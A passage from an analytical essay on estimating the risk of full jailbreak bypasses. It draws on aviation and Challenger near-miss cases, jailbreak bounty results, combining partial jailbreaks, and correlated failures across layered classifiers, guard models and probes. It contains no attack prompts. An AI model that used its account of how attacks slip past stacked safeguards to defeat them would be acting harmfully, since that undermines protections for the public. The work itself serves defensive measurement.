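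Without that evidence, the forecast could have varied widely. Very close encounters happened about 26 times a year. If one in 1,000 led to a collision, we would expect a collision every 38 years, and if one in 10,000 did, every 380 years. The accident itself is weak evidence about the probability, because one collision after 85 encounters is compatible with anything from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 16. Even that range is suspect, since investigators chose the airport because of the collision.

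A comparison between airports would not have revealed the danger either. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners issue commands to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Crews near the airport received 13.9 of these commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the systems suppress these commands below 900 feet on descent, to avoid nuisance alarms near the ground, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. The measure could not register encounters where the risk was greatest, so the low count was not evidence of safety there.

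The data were much better at showing where and how an accident might happen. All 85 very close encounters involved arriving airplanes. A helicopter flying at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet over the river's east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach to runway 33, where the jet was about to land. Of 523 helicopter flights through that part of the route, 260 exceeded the height limit at least once. About 7% of airplanes landing toward the north used runway 33.

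An analyst could have arranged these facts in a simple event tree. The last branch would have been the chance that neither crew saw the other aircraft in time and that the controller did not intervene. Homendy cites a model based on test flights in which two aircraft closed at 120 knots in daylight. A pilot without an alert had less than an 85% chance of spotting the other aircraft until 12 seconds before impact. The tree would still have given a very uncertain frequency, but it would have shown that the design left pilots' eyesight as one of the few remaining protections.

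Controllers at the airport had reached much the same conclusion without a calculation. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the later accident. A working group of controllers then proposed moving or eliminating that part of the helicopter route, and later asked for warnings about collision hotspots on pilots' charts. The FAA did not move the route, and it rejected the warnings, saying that "hotspot" was a term for hazards on the airport surface. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the accident's probable cause.

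The FAA removed the section of the route in March 2025, six weeks after the collision. It could have made the same decision in 2013 without knowing whether to expect an accident in ten years or in two hundred. Near-miss data can show what needs fixing even when they are too weak to support an upper limit.

### Damage mistaken for a margin

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. On several early flights, gas reached the rings and eroded them partway through. No joint failed completely, and NASA kept flying. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

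The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he described how officials had interpreted the erosion. On one earlier flight, the erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when a cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

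Feynman objected that a part has a safety factor only if it can carry more than the expected load without damage. He compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but the beam has no safety factor, because the engineers did not expect any crack and don't know why this one stopped. The shuttle's designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. The depth of the erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood, so it might have been three times as deep on the next flight.

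The shuttle's record of successful flights was also less reassuring than it seemed. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which gives a 95% upper limit of 11.7% on the probability of loss per flight. Feynman found that working engineers put the probability at around 1 in 100 and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000, and the flight record was compatible with both estimates.

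The O-ring damage was informative only to someone who compared damaged flights with undamaged ones. The evening before the launch, engineers worried about the cold, and they and the managers discussed the temperatures of earlier damaged flights. Some of those flights had been cold and some warm, so no clear pattern emerged. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that damage was more common in cold launches. All four launches below 65°F had damaged rings in these joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches with recovered boosters.

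Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) showed in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* how an analyst could have used this record to estimate the risk of disaster. They estimated how the chance of ring damage depended on temperature, then combined it with estimates of the further steps from damage to disaster. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, roughly the temperature at Challenger's launch, and around 2% at 60°F. They knew in hindsight what to look for, and 31°F was far colder than any previous launch, so the exact figure is doubtful. But the partial failures were clear evidence that cold made a full failure more likely.

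A developer who keeps only the transcripts of partial bypasses has the same gap in the record. If ten partial bypasses all used long conversations, that may be because long conversations weaken the safeguard, or because nearly every tester used them. The developer can't tell which without records of the attempts that failed entirely.

### Why do people find near misses reassuring?

In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a manager who had skipped safety checks under time pressure on an unmanned space mission. Some participants read that the mission succeeded without problems, and others that a design flaw destroyed the spacecraft. A third group read that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck, because the sun was in a favorable position.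 This group rated the manager about as highly as the group that read of a problem-free success.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather or stop and protect it. Those who learned that the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive. All participants were told the same odds of damage, so the earlier escapes were no reason to expect a safer drive. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses made the danger feel smaller without changing people's estimates of its probability.

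In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin showed that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People took fewer precautions against the next hazard when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, which suggested resilience, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, which suggested vulnerability. The researchers found this pattern for hurricanes at home, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Most of the decisions were about hypothetical situations, so the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain.

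The reassuring interpretation can also change how people work over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage. Homendy applies the term to Washington, where visual separation had worked so often that both sides relied on it too much. An Army instructor admitted that when he knew an aircraft was far away, he sometimes told controllers he had it in sight before he did. Controllers assumed such statements were true. Each uneventful flight seemed to confirm that the system worked, even though its checks were weakening.

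### When is each interpretation justified?

Taking comfort from a near miss is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows the completion probability, each near miss lowers the best estimate of it. This reasoning didn't apply to the participants in the rover experiment, because they already knew the odds. For the O-rings, the probability was unknown but depended heavily on temperature, so survival on a warm day was weak evidence of survival on a cold one.

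Reading near misses as evidence of resilience is justified when a particular protection stopped the accident and there is reason to think it would do so again. From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near Washington triggered 78 commands to climb or descend on airliners. No collision followed, but most of those aircraft would probably have missed each other anyway. If only ten were on course to collide, we could be 95% confident that the warning system and the pilots' response to it fail less than 26% of the time. If all 78 were, the limit would be 3.8%. Either limit applies only above 900 feet, because the system doesn't issue commands below that height. The crew of the jet that crashed heard a traffic alert some 20 seconds before impact, but they were too low to receive a command.

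Reading a near miss as a sign of vulnerability is justified when chance prevented the accident, or when nobody knows what did. If two aircraft pass 200 feet apart and neither crew is aware of the other, the earlier protections failed and no later one was tested. The near miss is evidence that the same failure could happen again with the aircraft on slightly different paths, and end in a collision.

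One near miss can support both conclusions about different parts of a system. When the output filter blocks a recipe that the restaurant's assistant has written out, the refusal training has failed, but the filter has worked once against this attack. If the attacker had instead received half the recipe and given up, the missing half would not be evidence that any safeguard had worked.

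## Does answering some harmful questions predict answering all of them?

Red-teamers often find attacks that get answers to only some of a set of harmful questions, such as six out of eight. How close such an attack is to a full bypass depends largely on whether attacks that get one answer tend to get the others too.

### Eight questions at 60% each

Suppose attacks on the restaurant assistant have, on average, a 60% chance of getting each of the eight sauce recipes. If success on one recipe is independent of success on the others, the chance of getting all eight is 0.6^8, or about one in 60.

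If success on each recipe were independent, an attack that had already obtained seven recipes would still have only a 60% chance of obtaining the eighth. This is hard to believe, because an attack that has worked seven times has probably found a general weakness.

The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each attack its own probability of success, *θ*, which is the same for every question. A beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β* describes how *θ* varies between attacks. The average of *θ* is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the correlation between success on any two questions is 1/(*α* + *β* + 1). For an average of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.5, *α* must be 0.6 and *β* must be 0.4. Many attacks then have a *θ* close to 0 or 1, so they work on almost every question or almost none.

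The chance of getting all eight recipes is

*α*/(*α* + *β*) × (*α* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*α* + 7)/(*α* + *β* + 7),

which is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.95, or about 0.29. Each factor is the chance of getting the next recipe after getting all the previous ones. It starts at 60%, rises to 80% after one success and reaches 95% after seven. The average success rate per question hasn't changed, but a full bypass is 17 times as likely as under independence.

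*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same statistical model for repeated attempts at one harmful question, whereas this section uses it for one attempt at each of several questions.

The table shows how the correlation affects the completion probability when a partial bypass means getting more than five of the eight recipes. The average is 0.6 in every row.

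| Correlation | Chance of more than five | Chance of all eight | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.017 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% |

A calculation in an appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, depends heavily on this correlation. It models a harmful project in which the attacker has to complete all 50 steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, in which case the step succeeds 95% of the time. Otherwise the attacker gets a partial answer, and the step succeeds half the time. The 60% is based on the best red-teamer in Anthropic's tests, who got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If the steps are independent, the safeguards make the project about 100,000 times less likely to succeed.

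Suppose that 60% of attackers get detailed answers at every step and the other 40% get only partial answers throughout. The chance of a detailed answer at each step is still 60%, but the safeguards now reduce the average chance of success by a factor of only 1.7. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and list independence among its simplifications. They also believe that 60% greatly overstates what most attackers could achieve, because it comes from the best of more than a hundred participants.

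### The first tests on people

The data behind that 60% came from a two-month bounty program. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to find one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports met the usual half-detail threshold on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six.

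Those nine reports are evidence that success on one question is correlated with success on others. Just over 30 reports, or about 30%, succeeded on the easiest question. Even if every question had been that easy, only about one report in 113 would be expected to have more than six passes if successes were independent. But the correlation may partly reflect the testers' effort. If some testers wrote up a method after trying it on two questions while others worked through all ten, the number of passes would vary between reports even if the safeguard's failures were independent.

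The questions also differed greatly in difficulty, and the hardest had only four successful reports. The beta-binomial model assumes that all questions are equally hard, so it can badly overestimate the chance of a full bypass when one question is much harder than the rest. If an attack always gets the seven easiest recipes but gets the hardest only 4% of the time, the model with a correlation of 0.5 puts its completion probability after seven successes at 95% instead of 4%. For the same reason, an attack that gets the hardest recipe and misses an easy one should worry the chain more than an attack that gets all but the hardest, although both get seven out of eight.

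One report at first seemed to get all ten questions answered. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable for setting an upper limit on the classifiers' failure rate, but an attacker would benefit whichever part of the system failed. With no full bypass among 183 active testers, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a full bypass is 1.6% per tester. Counting this report as a bypass raises the limit to 2.6%.

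We can't infer much about a commercial product from either figure, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A safeguard that blocks so many harmless requests should be harder to get past than one that customers would accept.

Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's updated announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports more than 300,000 interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort by 339 people. All 339 got past the first question. Six got past the seventh, and four of those also got past the eighth.

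The probability of getting all eight answers therefore depends on where we start counting. Only 1.2% of the people who had one answer went on to get all eight, compared with two-thirds of those who had seven. This difference does not show that success on one question is correlated with success on the others. Going from 339 people to four over seven further questions requires an average pass rate of 53% per question, and the last step, which four out of six people passed, is compatible with any pass rate from 22% to 96%, which includes 53%. Some participants may also have lost interest or run out of time.

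For the first five days, nobody got past all eight questions. If all 339 people had joined by then, an analyst would have calculated an upper limit of 0.9% on each person's chance of success. Two days later the observed rate was 1.2%. The safeguard hadn't changed, but participants had learned from their earlier attempts, and on the third day Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. The chance of success probably rose during the week, so the early results were a poor guide to the last two days.

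Anthropic judged that only one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the method needed substantial changes for some questions, and decided that the other two did not qualify. The demonstration therefore produced between one and four full bypasses, depending on the definition, which puts the 95% upper limit between 1.4% and 2.7% per person.

### Four safeguards compared

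The best data on partial and full bypasses of the same safeguards come from a January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which compares four of Anthropic's systems. The "last-generation" system had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. The "exchange classifier" assessed each output together with its input. The "two-stage cascade" screened every exchange with a classifier that took little compute and sent suspicious ones to a better classifier. The "production-grade" system replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple detector applied to the model's internal activity.

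Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five, so the third column of this table also includes the attacks in the fourth.

| System | Queries | Attacks that passed on more than five | Attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
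| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Across all four systems, five of the 21 high-risk attacks (24%) were full bypasses. If attacks succeed on each question 60% of the time on average, this share is far above the 5% expected when successes are independent, and close to the 26% expected when their correlation is 0.2. But the share alone does not determine the correlation, because a correlation of about 0.4 would give a similar share if attacks succeeded on each question only 10% of the time on average.

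The zero for the two-stage cascade may also be less comparable with the other results than it appears. For the first two systems and the last one, Cunningham and colleagues describe a full bypass as all eight answers at half the detail of an unguarded model. For the cascade, they write that no attack got all eight answers at a level of detail "similar to a model without safeguards". If that means full detail, an attack that got all eight answers at half detail would count as a full bypass of those three systems but not of the cascade.

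### Does the partial bypass help the last system?

The production-grade system had one high-risk vulnerability and no full bypass in 198,000 queries. If we ignore the vulnerability, the zero-failure upper bound is 3/198,000, or about 1.5 full bypasses per 100,000 queries.

We can treat the vulnerability as a precursor to a full bypass. Every attack that passes on all eight questions also passes on more than five, so the rate of full bypasses is the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities multiplied by the completion probability. We can estimate the first factor from the 198,000 queries and use the ratio of 5 in 21 from the four systems combined for the second.

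Both factors are uncertain, and we want at most a 5% chance that the final limit is too low. Allowing each factor a 2.5% chance of error is enough, so we need a 97.5% upper limit on each:

- one vulnerability is compatible with an expected number as high as 5.57, or 2.8 per 100,000 queries;
- five completions in 21 are compatible with a completion probability as high as 0.47.

Their product is 1.3 full bypasses per 100,000 queries, only about 12% below the bound of 1.5.

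The gain is small because the counts are small. Multiplying the observed rate of vulnerabilities by the observed ratio gives a best estimate of 0.12 full bypasses per 100,000 queries, and the upper limit is 11 times that. Most of the difference comes from having observed just one vulnerability, since the upper limit on that count is more than five times the count itself. The limit on the completion probability then roughly doubles the result. If we knew that the completion probability was exactly 5 in 21, we could use the full 5% error allowance on the vulnerability rate, and the upper limit would fall to 0.57 per 100,000 queries.

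The gain would also have disappeared if the red-teamers had found one more attack of the same kind. With two high-risk vulnerabilities, the graded limit is 1.7, which is above the zero-failure bound, compared with 0.88 with none. The two-stage cascade had five such vulnerabilities, and the same method gives it a limit of 0.97, nearly twice its zero-failure bound of 0.53.

Borrowing the ratio is also questionable because it may differ between older and newer systems. Five of 15 high-risk attacks on the two older systems were full bypasses, getting all eight answers, compared with none of six on the two newer systems. If all four systems had the same completion probability, a split this uneven would still happen about 15% of the time, so we can't tell from these data whether the newer systems are different. Using only the older systems gives a limit of 1.7 per 100,000 queries for the production-grade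 system, which is worse than the limit from ignoring the grades. Using only the newer ones gives 1.3.

Changes to the test give good reason to expect the ratios to differ. Before testing the two newer systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. One unusually hard question can keep nearly every attack from getting past seven, so new questions could change the completion probability even if the safeguard stayed the same. Anthropic also gave testers sample questions with their rubrics, raised the reward for universal attacks and lowered it for narrower ones. These changes should have encouraged testers to complete a promising attack, and perhaps discouraged them from reporting an incomplete one. Either effect would raise the ratio, so zero completions in six attacks is a more encouraging result, though six is a small sample.

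The systems also protected different models. The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production-grade system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model made little difference to their comparison of the first two systems, because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. The classifiers may mostly determine whether an attack gets through, but a more capable model can lose less detail under attack, so the same attack could pass on eight questions instead of six.

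### How much work goes into one trial?

The limit of 1.5 per 100,000 queries is calculated as if every query were a separate chance of success. But the testers made their 198,000 queries to the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds, so most were presumably small adjustments to earlier attempts or the output of scripts.

A successful attack took far longer than one query. Testers reported that the four full bypasses of the last-generation system took an average of 27 hours each, and the one full bypass of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If 100 hours counts as one trial, the production-grade system went through about 17 trials without a full bypass, which puts the upper limit on the chance of one at 16% per trial. With 30-hour trials, the limit is 5%. All these figures describe the same record, but quoting the rate per query makes the safeguard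 seem much stronger than quoting it per 100 hours.

The conversion to hours still assumes that each hour has the same chance of success. If a few testers are much better than the rest, or if people make progress over many hours, a determined expert could have a much higher chance than 16%. The number of independent testers would be useful here, but the paper gives only queries and hours. It also counts queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter removes people who used the free access for other purposes, but it would also remove the queries of a skilled attacker who rarely triggered a refusal.

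*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends publishing records of individual attempts, along with failure rates for different numbers of attempts. With such records, an analyst could group the queries by tester and calculate how the chance of a full bypass grows with effort.

The same problem affects tests of newer models. According to SecurityWeek, an outside bounty program for Claude Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Counted as ten trials of 100 hours each, that result still gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance of a universal jailbreak per trial.

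### What experts found outside the bounty

The two-stage cascade is a rare case where we have evidence from outside the test. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this system.

The five high-risk vulnerabilities gave some warning that the absence of full bypasses may have been partly luck. If each had a one-in-three chance of being a full bypass, as the older systems' record suggests, we would have expected one or two full bypasses among the five, and the chance of none was only 13%. An analyst who looked only at full bypasses would have calculated an upper limit of about 0.5 per 100,000 queries and might have felt reassured.

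But the footnote doesn't prove that the graded limit of 0.97 was more accurate. The experts may have made millions of automated queries, and then several full bypasses would be consistent with either limit. Their attacks were also better than those of the bounty's participants, and neither limit applies to a different group of attackers. The experts might have found universal jailbreaks even if the bounty had produced no high-risk vulnerabilities.

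If testers of this kind had attacked all four systems for the same number of hours, we could see whether systems with more partial bypasses in the bounty were easier for the experts to defeat, but we have only one footnote about one system. The paper mentions no such jailbreak for the production-grade system, which could mean that the experts failed or that they tried less hard.

### Combining partial jailbreaks

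So far, a full bypass has meant one method that gets every answer, but someone who needs eight answers may not care whether they came from one method or three. After the 2025 bounty, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap in the safeguard. The gap is more serious if different jailbreaks work on different questions, because someone could combine the answers.

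Suppose three attacks on the restaurant assistant get six recipes each. If each attack misses a random pair of recipes, the three together have an 88% chance of getting all eight. If all three miss the same two, they still get only six between them.

Correlation across questions and correlation across attacks have different effects. A single universal jailbreak is more likely if an attack that works on one question tends to work on the others. Combining partial jailbreaks is less useful if every attack fails on the same questions. To measure how far the attacks overlap, we need a record of which questions each attack got answered, not just how many.

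Each of the five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade got at least six of the eight answers, but we don't know whether together they got all eight. If their misses fell at random, there is a 99% chance that they did. In that case, the bounty's count of full bypasses would rise from zero to at least one under a definition that allows combinations. But the count could still be zero if all five attacks failed on the same question, or if they were variants of the same method.

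For the 2025 bounty, Sharma and colleagues pooled each participant's reports and found that nobody had obtained more than six answers at full detail. They did not pool reports across participants. Even the hardest question had four reports that passed at half detail, so the participants as a group had passing answers to all ten. If they had shared their methods, they would have had a full bypass by the half-detail standard, although Anthropic counted no single report as one. This group result probably overstates what a real attacker would have gained, because the best reports mostly exploited the grading.

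Bounty programs differ on whether they offer a prize for combining several jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and listed no prize for combining jailbreaks, though OpenAI could reward partial success at its discretion. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 for an ongoing program.

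The number of questions is also part of the definition, and its effect depends on how correlated the answers are. If an attack has a 60% chance of getting each answer and the answers are independent, it is 13 times as likely to get all of five answers as all of ten. With a correlation of 0.5, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Two programs that use different numbers of questions can therefore have similar or very different standards, and telling which requires an estimate of the correlation.

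There is a reasonable case for requiring a single method. Sharma and colleagues argue that people without expertise need a method that works reliably, because they can't check whether the answers are correct. Someone with three partial jailbreaks has to know which one to trust for each question. Participants in the public demonstration could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to find out by following the instructions. A person who needs only one method also makes fewer failed attempts, which gives the developer fewer chances to notice.

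For these reasons, combined jailbreaks are less dangerous than universal ones, but that doesn't justify leaving them out when the harm requires every answer and the attacker can get each one separately. In the demonstration, four people got all eight answers, and Anthropic ruled that two of them had not used a universal jailbreak. In a later summary of the testing of its first-generation classifiers, Anthropic said that participants had found one universal jailbreak. This is accurate under its definition, but it omits the two people who got all eight answers without one.

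If combinations of partial jailbreaks count as a full bypass, each trial has to be a person or a team rather than a single query or attack. The completion probability then depends on which jailbreaks the team already has. Even a jailbreak that gets only one question answered can complete the set if all the others missed that question. To bound the probability of this kind of bypass, an analyst needs to know which questions each attack got answered and which attackers could have shared their methods.

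## Does getting past some layers predict getting past all of them?

Suppose the restaurant assistant has two layers, refusal training and an output filter. An attacker who gets the model to write out a recipe has defeated the refusal training, and the completion probability is the chance that the filter fails too. That chance can be far higher than the filter's ordinary failure rate, as with the feedwater pumps at Turkey Point.

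### Two layers that each fail 10% of the time

The chance of getting past a whole stack is the chance of getting past the first layer, times the chance of getting past each later layer given that the attack has already got past all the earlier ones. This product rule always holds, but a common shortcut replaces each conditional chance with the layer's ordinary failure rate, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers "and nobody says what a layer is worth", and that the simple multiplication needs correcting wherever independence fails.

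For two layers with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact chance that both fail on the same input as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two failures. If each layer fails 10% of the time, this comes to 1% plus 9% times *ρ*. Independent layers therefore fail together 1% of the time, and layers with a correlation of 0.5 do so 5.5% of the time. The completion probability after one layer has failed rises from 10% to 55%.

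Even a low correlation between two layers' failures can mean that one of the layers is useless. If one layer fails 10% of the time and the other 1%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.30. At that value, every attack that defeats the stronger layer also defeats the weaker one, so the weaker one adds no protection.

The product rule also assumes that an attack has to defeat every layer, which isn't true of every system with several classifiers. In the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, an attack that the lightweight first classifier doesn't flag never reaches the better second one. If each classifier independently missed 10% of attacks, the cascade would miss 19%, not the 1% given by the product rule, so the first classifier needs a low threshold for flagging for this design to be safe.

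### Why do separately built systems fail together?

Engineers faced the same problem when they began using several versions of a program to guard against bugs, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that combined three versions by voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some were less reliable than the best single versions.

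Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two versions both fail on that input with probability *θ*², and averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

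The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately built versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that one attack in ten on the restaurant assistant is hard to stop. Each layer misses 55% of the hard attacks and 5% of the others, which averages 10%. For any particular attack, the two layers fail independently. Once an attack has got past the refusal training, the chance that it is a hard one rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that it also gets past the filter rises from 10% to 32.5%. The two layers therefore fail together on 3.25% of attacks, rather than the 1% that multiplying their average failure rates would give. The effect is much larger when most inputs are trivially easy. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, a single version fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%,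 about 110 times the figure for independent failures.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by deliberately different methods. A problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. An input filter misses 18% of one kind and 2% of the other, while an output filter has the opposite strengths. Each filter misses 10% overall, but if they fail independently within each kind, both miss only 0.36% of attacks. Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could yet justify assuming such a negative correlation in a real system, and they advised measuring the dependence.

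### Limits that do not require independence

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies these models to deliberate attacks. It uses the internet's 13 root name servers to show that the protection extra servers provide depends on the attack. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers share a software flaw, attacking all of them takes hardly more effort than attacking one.

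They also derived an upper limit on how often both layers fail, which holds however the failures are related. The two layers can't both fail more often than the better one fails. The analyst can take the lower failure rate for each type of attack and average these rates, weighted by how common each type is. In the example of the two filters, the better filter for each type misses 2% of attacks, so both filters miss at most 2% of all attacks. An analyst with only the overall failure rates would get a limit of 10%.

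In this example, the 2% limit holds for any mix of the two kinds of attack the attacker chooses, but it doesn't cover a third, untested kind. It also holds only if both layers work as they did in the separate tests. For instance, if one layer rewrites the prompt before the other checks it, the second layer's failure rate may change.

*Conservative Bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 Software-Based System* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes assessors who try to allow for dependence between components by using a pessimistic failure rate for each and multiplying the rates. The result may still be too low. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail together 5.5% of the time. An analyst who doubles both rates to be safe and multiplies them gets only 4%.

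Littlewood and Povyakalo instead start from the assessor's confidence that the dependence is no worse than independence. In a simple version, an analyst who is 90% sure of that, and allows for complete overlap otherwise, would put the chance of joint failure at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. Because of the 10% doubt, improving each layer helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. If both rates fall from 10% to 1%, the chance of joint failure falls to 0.11%, rather than the 0.01% that multiplication gives.

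### Seven safeguards around two small models

In August 2026 Alotaibi and Ahmed published a detailed test of how such dependence works in a stack of safeguards against jailbreaks. Their seven safeguards were:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and responses;
- two probes that read the protected model's internal activity, one at an early stage of processing and one midway;
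- a filter for improbable text and another for unusual tokens;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- an aggregator that runs several altered copies of each prompt and returns a response from the majority.

They put these safeguards around two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and used 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviors. They used an automated attack to search for a way past each safeguard, and repeated every search three times.

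The researchers first measured shared weakness by behavior, checking whether the same behaviors got through when the attack adapted to each safeguard separately. This does not show that any single prompt would defeat both safeguards. An attacker might get the tomato sauce recipe past the refusal training with one prompt and past the output filter with another, yet have no prompt that gets past both.

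On Vicuna, the correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These aren't strong evidence of shared blind spots, because two runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that by more than 0.026, far less than the variation between runs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily attacks drew each behavior from the unprotected model, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. This is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, in which some requests get past every safeguard more easily. On Llama 2, the adjustment reduced the average correlation by only 34%, so difficulty explains a smaller share there.

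The researchers sent 800 attack prompts to every safeguard to measure how often safeguards failed on the same input. On Vicuna, failures of the improbable-text filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Four of the seven safeguards returned Vicuna's own response to at least 770 of the 800 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. An attacker who gets past those four layers has achieved almost nothing, so the number of layers defeated is a poor measure of how close an attack came to a full bypass.

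The number of prompts a layer blocks can also be a poor measure of how much protection it adds. On Llama 2, the midway probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but made almost no difference to which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all the safeguards together. The table compares the results with the share of behaviors that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately. Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviors with Vicuna and 15% with Llama 2.

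| Stack | Implied by separate tests | Strongest layer alone | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 47.3% | 64.7% | 57.3% |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2, six layers without the guard model | 1.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 2, all seven layers | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

For the six layers on Vicuna, multiplying the separate failure rates predicts that about 14% of behaviors would get past all of them. Counting the behaviors that got past every layer in separate tests raises the estimate to 47.3%, because it accounts for some behaviors being easier than others. The six layers combined failed on 57.3% of behaviors. Adding the other five layers to the strongest one reduced the attack's success by 7.4 percentage points, less than half the 17.4 points that the separate tests implied.

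Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining gap to interactions between layers, but luck in the search probably explains much of it. The two text filters blocked almost nothing, and the attack succeeded on 72% of behaviors against the pair, compared with the 65% estimated from separate tests. Two searches against Vicuna with no safeguard would each succeed on about 74% of behaviors, but with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, both would succeed on only 67%. Requiring success in two separate searches therefore lowers the estimate by about seven points even without a safeguard. Whatever causes the gap, an upper limit based on such separate tests could be too low.

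Results on harmless prompts are clearer evidence that the layers interact, since those prompts involved no search. The seven layers together refused 83 of 100, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. That interaction made the stack stricter, so it doesn't explain the extra successful attacks.

### When the strongest layer meets a different attack

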